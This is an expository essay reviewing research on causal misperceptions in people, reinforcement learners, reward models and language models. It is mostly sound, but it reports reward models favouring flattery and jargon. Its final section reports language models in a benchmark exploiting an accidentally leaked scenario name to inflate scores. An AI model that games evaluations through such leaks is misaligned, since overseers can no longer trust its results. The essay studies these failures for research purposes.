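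The argument depends on assuming that the two recovery rates are unrelated. Someone who knows that many drugs do nothing should expect the rates to be similar, and should therefore estimate a smaller gap between them.

Another argument is that the two groups may have differed from the start. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, equal recovery rates are a sign that it works. For example, if 80% of the treated patients recovered but only 60% would have done so without the drug, it raised their chances by 20 percentage points. In a 2026 study by Ng and colleagues, which Ambuehl and colleagues also review, participants assumed without prompting that untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness.

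This is a reasonable suspicion about real medical records, but it also lets people keep a false belief after seeing a comparison that should refute it. A dieter who noticed that they were equally healthy with and without the supplement could conclude that they had been taking it on days when they would otherwise have felt worse. More data of the same kind wouldn't change their mind. To rule that explanation out, they would need to decide at random when to take the supplement, for instance by tossing a coin.

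### The Dieter's Dilemma in the laboratory

The economists Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang turned the Dieter's Dilemma into an experiment, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise. Participants spent 100 rounds with a system of three yes-or-no variables: an action, an indicator and an outcome that the action did not affect. They then predicted what would happen under every possible intervention and drew a graph of what they thought caused what.

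The experiment tested whether people's beliefs could come from fitting a causal graph to the data, as Spiegler's theory assumes. Ambuehl and Huang proved that, in this task, only the chain from action to indicator to outcome could lead someone to think that the action affects the outcome. Anyone who believes in that chain should also think that the action would be useless if the indicator were held fixed. For the dieter, a supplement that works only by changing a blood chemical can't help if a doctor is keeping the level of that chemical constant. Participants' beliefs did not follow this pattern.

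People who are unsure which causal graph is right might average over several. Ambuehl and Huang worked out what beliefs this could produce, and the data contradicted that version of the theory too. Participants' beliefs were still about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of graphs than to a random benchmark, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

Participants' numerical beliefs predicted their choices well, but the graphs they drew did not. In slides from September 2025, Ambuehl and colleagues gave the preliminary summary that people form the wrong graph but don't act on it, possibly because they misjudge how strong its links are. In a setting where Ambuehl and Huang could compare beliefs with the effects in the data, many participants thought the effects were about a quarter of their real size.

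As mentioned earlier, people's choices did move in the directions that the theory predicts, but by much less.

A weak response can reduce or increase the loss. In an extreme case, people use the supplement on half of days, whatever it costs.

| Cost of the supplement | Average daily loss in personal equilibrium | Average daily loss if people take it on half of days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
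| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

People who respond weakly to feedback lose less on a cheap supplement, because they don't take it every day, but more on an expensive one, because the feedback does less to protect them.

Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a new experiment, planned for 1,080 participants and due to finish by September 2026. The registration contains no results, but the design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier evidence. According to the *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”*, each condition lasts 80 rounds, and the analysis of choices uses only the last 30, when participants have less reason to act out of curiosity. Participants also make a high-stakes decision that reveals how much they would pay to take the action, or would need to be paid. When the action is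 useless, the amount they would pay measures the false belief in money.

Some participants face a system in which the chain is true and the numbers match those in the misleading version. If people interpret the data by assuming the chain is true, they should behave the same way in both versions. If they behave differently, something else must explain their choices.

The new experiment also includes a system in which acting on the false belief can strengthen it. In the Dieter's Dilemma, the chemical is normal if the person is healthy or has taken the supplement. An example of the new system would be a tonic that gives healthy people a burst of energy and does nothing for sick people, so energy requires both health and the tonic. Someone who is healthy half the time thinks the tonic creates energy and energy brings health.

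Suppose this person almost never takes the tonic. When they do, they feel energetic half the time, and they are always healthy when they feel energetic. On days when they don't feel energetic, they are healthy about half the time. By their reasoning, the tonic raises their chance of health by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 25 percentage points. If they instead take it almost every day, they are nearly always ill when they don't feel energetic, so the tonic seems to raise their chance of health by 50 points.

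If health is worth 1 point and taking the tonic subtracts 0.4, neither someone who never takes it nor someone who takes it every day has a reason to change. Both have the same false causal graph, but only the daily user loses points, at 0.4 a day. The analysis plan predicts two such stable patterns if choices are fairly consistent. If choices are noisy enough, it predicts only one, in which people take the tonic some of the time.

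### Stories that come with advice

People often get their causal beliefs from other people. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) gave participants causal stories in a series of experiments. In the 2022 version, as Ambuehl and colleagues describe it, participants saw a table of values for three yes-or-no variables (an action, an indicator and an outcome), together with a story about how these were connected. One story said that the action was necessary for the indicator and that the outcome always followed when the indicator was present. Another said that the action could prevent the outcome when the indicator was absent. The stories shifted participants' choices in the directions they suggested.

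But each story ended with advice, such as to choose the action more often than not, and this advice had similar effects on participants' behaviour when it came without any explanation. The experiment therefore shows that people can be led to a worse choice, but not that a false causal graph leads them to it. Some participants may have just followed the advice, and they might drop the habit as soon as someone advised them differently.

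People can be influenced by an interpretation of data even when they distrust its source. In a 2023 experiment by Kai Barron and Tilman Fries, also in the review by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants saw ten data points and an interpretation from someone they knew had an incentive to mislead them. The interpretation still changed their predictions.

### Traders and a chart they couldn't move

In *Trading on illusions* (2003), Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested 107 traders at four organisations for a related mistake, the illusion of control. A Bloomberg column reproduced in De Palma's *Illusion of Control* (2007) describes the task. A line on a screen moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told the traders that pressing Z, X or C might affect it, and afterwards asked how much influence they had had. The keys did nothing. Some traders realised this, while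 others were sure they had been in full control.

A trader who presses keys the whole time, like the tribe with the sunrise ritual, can't tell whether the action has any effect. To find out, the trader would have to stop pressing them for a while and see whether the line behaves differently.

Traders with a stronger illusion of control earned less, and their managers rated them lower. According to the column, they also had lower desk profits, but the illusion was not associated with worse risk management, analytical ability or people skills. *Trading on illusions* concludes that the illusion is harmful, at least in this kind of work.

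That conclusion treats a correlation as causal. The illusion might lead people to trade badly, but inexperience could also cause both the illusion and the low pay. Even if the illusion is to blame, the direction of the association doesn't show how much money traders lose because of it. The study was part of a three-year project on traders in investment banks. *Traders*, the book about the project, draws on interviews and personality measures as well as the computer task, but only an experiment that reduced some traders' illusions and then followed their results could measure the loss.

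The traders' mistake also differs from the umbrella agent's, and is usually easier to check. The traders were wrong about whether they could move the line, while the agent can raise the index but is wrong about the index's effect on the weather.

### Experience outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments measured beliefs, often as ratings of how strongly one thing causes another. Few also measured the resulting choices, so they provide little evidence about the size of the loss.

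Low stakes and short sessions weaken the experimental evidence less than they might seem to. Ambuehl and colleagues cite studies in which raising the stakes by orders of magnitude reduced biases only slightly or not at all. When psychologists spread similar learning tasks over days or weeks, the overall pattern of results was often the same.

A laboratory session makes learning easier in some ways. The experimenter has picked out the few variables that matter, and participants can see the outcome within seconds. A dieter has to work out what to record, and might wait years to learn whether a supplement prevented heart disease. People who never pay attention to a variable may never find out that it matters, however much experience they have. Researchers have observed this among seaweed farmers, whose living depends on knowing which variables matter. But people outside the laboratory can ask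 a doctor, read about other people's trials or copy a neighbour who is doing better, and most of these experiments left out such help.

Beliefs about interest rates show how long a causal mistake can last. In a 2024 study by Alberto Binetti and colleagues, 60% of Americans thought that high interest rates cause high inflation, and supported cutting rates to fight it. Most economists believe that higher rates lower inflation. One argument for the popular view, which many households have in mind, is that companies may pass on higher borrowing costs. But central banks also raise rates when inflation is high, so the public keeps seeing the two go up together. A household can't test its belief by changing the interest rate, and if it is wrong, it bears only a tiny share of the cost of the policy it votes for.

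## Whether learning algorithms discover the mistake

In 2020, Ashton built an example in which a standard learning algorithm made the mistake every time. A learning algorithm ought to discover the mistake easily because, unlike a household with a theory about interest rates, it can often try an action thousands of times and see what follows. Earlier, when Scott Garrabrant first listed the kinds of Goodhart failure, he could think of no good AI example of the causal kind. He thought most AI systems did not face such situations, and that those that did could easily avoid the error.

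### The dog and the barometer

In Ashton's problem, a dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. The air pressure is high or low with equal probability. The walk is sunny 90% of the time when the pressure is high and rainy 90% of the time when it is low. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that makes the next reading high, whatever the pressure is.

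| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

The dog can also stay in for another period, with or without pressing the button, and loses 1 point each time it stays in. In the simpler version of the problem, each period's pressure is independent of the last.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without the coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points. After a low reading, the chance of rain is 0.82, and leaving with the coat is worth 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84.

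The dog can do better by waiting for a high reading. Let V be the average return from this strategy. Half of the time the reading is high at once. Otherwise the dog loses a point and is back where it started, so

V = ½ × 5.12 + ½ × (V − 1)

which gives V = 4.12.

Suppose the dog presses the button after a low reading instead. It loses the same point, and the pressure changes just as it would have if the dog had waited. But the next reading is certain to be high, so it contains no information. The dog leaves without its coat and is equally likely to meet rain or sun, for an average of zero.

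| What the dog does after a low reading | Return after a low reading | Average over both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a high one | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Leaves with its coat | 1.84 | 3.48 |
| Presses the button, then leaves without its coat | −1 | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, on this problem ten times each. Such algorithms learn by trial and error from rewards. Both received the barometer reading and the current weather as inputs. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points, while A2C learned to wait in all ten and averaged 4.15.

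When Ashton let the algorithms see the pressure itself, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs and A2C in only seven, so DQN was not simply the weaker learner.

In a second experiment, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Low pressure now tended to last, which made waiting less attractive. A2C learned to follow the barometer and leave at once, unless the reading was low while the weather was fine, in which case it waited. It averaged 3.58. DQN still pressed the button after low readings, and in two runs also after some high ones, and averaged 0.87.

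A dog that made the mistake therefore lost about 2.7 points a walk, up from 2.1 in the first experiment. In the first experiment, a dog that pressed the button had an even chance of sun. In the second, a low reading also predicted rain in the next period, so a dog that ignored it met rain about two times in three.

### Why one algorithm pressed the button

DQN is "off-policy". It uses stored experience to estimate the value of the best strategy, whatever strategy it was following when it collected that experience. A2C is "on-policy", so it learns only about the strategy it is currently using.

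Ashton suggests that both the store and the off-policy learning misled DQN. The store did not record whether the dog had pressed the button in the previous period, so it mixed good walks that followed genuine high readings with disappointing ones that followed forced readings.

This could happen with Ashton's numbers. Suppose the algorithm has chosen among its four actions at random so far. Then 40% of its stored high readings are forced, and leaving without the coat after a high reading has averaged 0.6 × 5.12 = 3.07 points. Pressing the button subtracts a point and always leads to a high reading. Ashton's algorithms discount a reward one period later to 95% of its size, so pressing seems to be worth 0.95 × 3.07 − 1 = 1.92. Leaving with the coat is worth 1.84, so pressing looks slightly better.

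If the dog now presses after every low reading, half of its walks after high readings will follow a press. The average return from those walks falls to 2.56, pressing seems to be worth only 1.43, and the coat again seems the better choice. The same feedback protects the dieter in personal equilibrium. But an algorithm that keeps learning from its old random choices mixes the new evidence with the old, much like an agent that relies on a diary from before it started pushing the index. Ashton did not publish DQN's estimates, so the calculation shows only that old experience could have sustained the mistake.

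The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the two algorithms differ in several ways and Ashton did not test those differences one at a time. For example, A2C normally credits an action with the rewards of the next few steps, so a wet walk counts directly against the press that preceded it. DQN normally looks only one step ahead and credits the press with its estimate of the value of high readings in general.

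A bigger weakness is that the algorithms' inputs did not include whether the dog had just pressed the button. With that information, DQN could have learned without a causal graph that a forced high reading is worth nothing. Evidential decision theorists likewise argue that ordinary conditional probabilities are enough for an agent that takes its own actions into account.

Ashton concedes that giving the algorithm past observations and actions might solve the problem, but argues that real problems almost always contain hidden variables, whose effects can last longer than any record the algorithm keeps. That is a good reason to worry about larger problems, but the experiment shows only that an algorithm can make the mistake when it has no record of what it has just done. Ashton was surprised that A2C avoided the mistake with the same information, and did not rule out that its success was specific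 to this problem.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

An agent that remembers an action can still fail if it misinterprets that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes a related failure in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do with text.

In one example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

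This model predicts the expert perfectly. But suppose someone uses it to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Opening box 1 led to the prize in all its records, so it predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points, the frog is worth nothing, and opening the box takes away 8. The model would then predict a gain of 2 points, but acting on that prediction would lose 3 on average.

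The prize's location is a common cause of the expert's choice and of what the expert finds. It has no influence on the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose that a model should treat its own actions as interventions and everything else as observations. If θ is the box that holds the prize and a is the box opened, then

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

The first probability is right when the expert chooses, and the second is right when the model does. Using the second, the model predicts the prize half the time, as it should. Using the first for its own choices would be the same error the fund manager made by selling shares and then taking the falling index as a sign of rain. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example closer to the stock market. An expert makes a profit by buying only when conditions favour it, and a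 model trained on the expert's record predicts a profit whatever it does.

Experience does not always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The model imitated an expert who usually played the best machine, but had no information about which machine that was. They ran three trials of 20 rounds with each method.

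| How the model treats its own past choices | Payouts in each of the three trials |
|---|---|
| As evidence about which machine is best | 5, 15, 7 |
| As interventions | 12, 10, 10 |

In the trial with 5 payouts, the model played the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. Each time it chose that machine, it treated the choice as evidence that an expert would have chosen it too. The trial with 15 payouts went well because the model happened to settle on the best machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every trial. Six short trials are too few to measure the gain, but they illustrate how the error can reinforce itself.

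A language model is prone to this mistake because it predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier words. If it guesses that cheeseburgers are on a menu, it may treat that guess as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues add that if developers later train a model on text it generated, the training will reinforce its existing errors.

The damage depends on what else the model can observe. If the boxes had glass lids, the prize would be visible, and the model's own choice would add no information about where it is. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible in many settings where observations are this informative.

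They also suggest a way to train the error out. At each step, the model predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals the right action, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Only the model's own action goes into the history it sees at the next step. Because the model chose those actions without the expert's knowledge, they contain no information about the hidden facts, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence.

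This requires an expert who can respond during training. Recordings can't replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted as the model does. Even a set of recordings containing every possible sequence would not fix this, because the hidden facts still influenced what the expert did in each one. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of training from recordings alone.

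### Learning from what people do and like

Programs that learn by imitation can also rely on the wrong cue. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues called this "causal confusion" and illustrated it with a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the program may learn to brake when the light is on. It will predict the driver's braking in the recordings very well, but on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

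Sometimes an agent learns the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. The agent still reaches the coin this way unless someone moves it.

The same confusion can affect what an algorithm is rewarded for. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives new answers a score that indicates what people would prefer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, inconsistent choices and missing information all made learned rewards less accurate. Agents trained on the faulty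 rewards moved away from the situations in the training data and into ones where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

Accuracy and relevance make a written answer better, while length and formatting may only be correlated with quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) draws this distinction in a causal graph and notes that a reward model trained on people's choices may become sensitive to both kinds of feature.

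Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for this by intervening on the answers. They used a language model to exaggerate one feature of each answer, such as jargon, while changing as little else as possible. They tested five features, with 100 questions for each, and asked three people to compare each pair of answers. They then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

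The models chose the exaggerated answer more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% of those about lists, because people liked lists too. The general language models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

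Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. People may have chosen jargon more often partly because those who know a subject well both give better answers and use more of its vocabulary. In the rewritten pairs, where knowledge of the subject no longer varied, people were slightly less likely to choose answers with the five features (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose them (+0.36).

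Retraining the models on pairs with the exaggerated answer marked as the worse one reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. The models did about as well as before on a general benchmark.

The direction of such a bias can depend on the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models chose the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematics problems. Longer answers may be more thorough in conversation but more confused in mathematics. A method that separated the causes of quality from the features that accompany them made the average score nearly the same at every length.

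A faulty reward can also affect a finished product. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a signal meant to reward good answers also rewarded metaphors about mythical creatures. *The goblins are the paperclips* reports that, in OpenAI's audit, the signal scored answers with creature words higher than comparable answers without them in 76.2% of datasets. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to other personalities.

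OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the faulty signal and filtered creature words out of the training data to fix the problem. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often.

A language model that writes lists or mentions goblins because training rewarded it need not have a false belief about what makes an answer good. It may be like an employee who carries an umbrella to earn a bonus. The mistake is in the reward model and in the judgment of anyone who relies on its scores.

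### Asking language models to find causes

Language models reason well about causes when they are given the causal graph. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. For instance, gloomy weather or bad economic news might lower the index. If the index has fallen and the news was bad, the weather becomes a less likely explanation. People adjust too little for this, and they tend to assume that one cause makes the other more likely. Most of the models adjusted strongly and treated the causes as independent.

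As with the participants in Hagmayer and Sloman's experiment, this doesn't show that the models could find the right graph from data.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which a treatment made no difference. In one example, 40% of patients recovered whether or not they took a pill. The models rated each treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective).

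| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge of the medicines can't explain the ratings, since the models rated invented medicines at least as highly as real ones. However, the only correct answer was at one end of the scale, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. They also did not ask the models to reason step by step, and all three models are now old.

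A model that can run its own tests doesn't have to rely on a list. Psychologists study this kind of learning with a machine that lights up when the right objects are placed on it. Under an "or" rule, any one of the right objects is enough, while under an "and" rule all of them must be on the machine together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reinforcement learning and imitation programs learned the arrangements they saw in training but could not handle new ones.

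In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the machine into a text game for language models. The models did worse with the "and" rule than with the "or" rule, though a program that always picked the most informative test solved both perfectly. Some models at times explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random. Most models still made mistakes when the researchers gave them the results of the first program's tests, so poor exploration was only part of the problem. Like human adults, the models favored "or" explanations, while four-year-olds followed the evidence more closely. Prompting the models to list many possible explanations and rule them out one by one reduced the bias.

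Later models did much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults and six language models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. They counted how many identified both the rule and the right objects.

| | Solved with an "and" rule | Solved with an "or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
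| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Under the "and" rule, GPT-5 solved 92% of its trials and the adults 67%. Samiei and colleagues also tested another 204 adults who could not see the results of their own tests. Some of them only watched someone else's tests, and 45% of this group identified the right objects under the "and" rule, compared with 69% of the adults who ran their own tests. Others proposed tests but saw the results of a different person's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. Choosing an action helps people learn about causes if they can see what that action does.

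Agents can also waste their tests by trying only examples that fit what they already believe. In one psychology experiment, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. If the rule is "any increasing numbers", the answer will be yes, and they won't learn that their guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the error, because it fits the real rule but not their guess.

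In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to eleven language models, which mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Models that tried more often to disprove their guesses found the rule more often. Among models that reasoned at length before answering, asking them to consider opposites, or to look for two complementary rules at once, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

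Longer reasoning did not by itself improve the tests. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the puzzles without extended reasoning and 41% with it, but it tried to disprove its guess less often when using extended reasoning. The model apparently used its evidence better rather than collecting better evidence.

### Drones with broken antennas

Real data are often misleading because of how people collected them. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this problem into a test for 30 language models. Each model designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. It can try designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches, and then submits a final design, which the researchers test on 1,000 more.

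The model can inspect damage only on drones that survive. In one group of scenarios, most survivors have broken antennas because a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. The damage seems to suggest that antennas need more protection, but strengthening them makes drones less likely to survive. Other scenarios have a common cause, as in the umbrella example. Hidden electromagnetic interference affects both the drones' altitude and their chance of failure, so altitude predicts survival without causing it.

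Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 68.0% of its drones surviving. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and the original design achieves 49%. If 82% is a typical optimum, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a little more than half of the possible improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the selection bias from the drones shown to the models, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

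More reasoning did not reliably help here either. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% on its standard reasoning setting, 67.8% on a higher one and 65.4% on the highest. Better software for running experiments raised the scores of five models by an average of 6.9 points, so some of the gap came from how the models went about the work rather than from their understanding of causes. These scores can't be used to judge the newer models released since.

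In almost 10% of sessions with the antenna scenarios, models found the right setting and then moved away from it. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the antenna's protection to the best range and saw 70% of its drones survive, but then submitted a design with twice as much protection. A model that had worked out why less protection helped would have had a reason to keep it low.

The models also had to explain their designs, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Other language models graded these explanations, and their grades agreed only moderately on this part, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Still, among designs that had done very well in the small trial batches, those whose explanations were graded as causally sound did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse, which suggests that part of the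 latter group's earlier success was luck.

In preliminary runs, some models got high scores another way, by using the name of the hidden scenario, which the software accidentally revealed. A name such as "deployment zone trap" reveals much about the scenario. Depending on the model, 20% to 62% of final reports repeated the name. In those trials, knowing it raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak and collected their main results again.

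Using the leaked name really does raise a model's score, so a model that uses it isn't making a causal mistake, even though the researchers wanted it to learn from experiments. The remedies also differ. A dog that presses the button to bring out the sun should stop once it learns that the button doesn't affect the weather, but explaining how antennas work would give a model no reason to ignore the leaked name.
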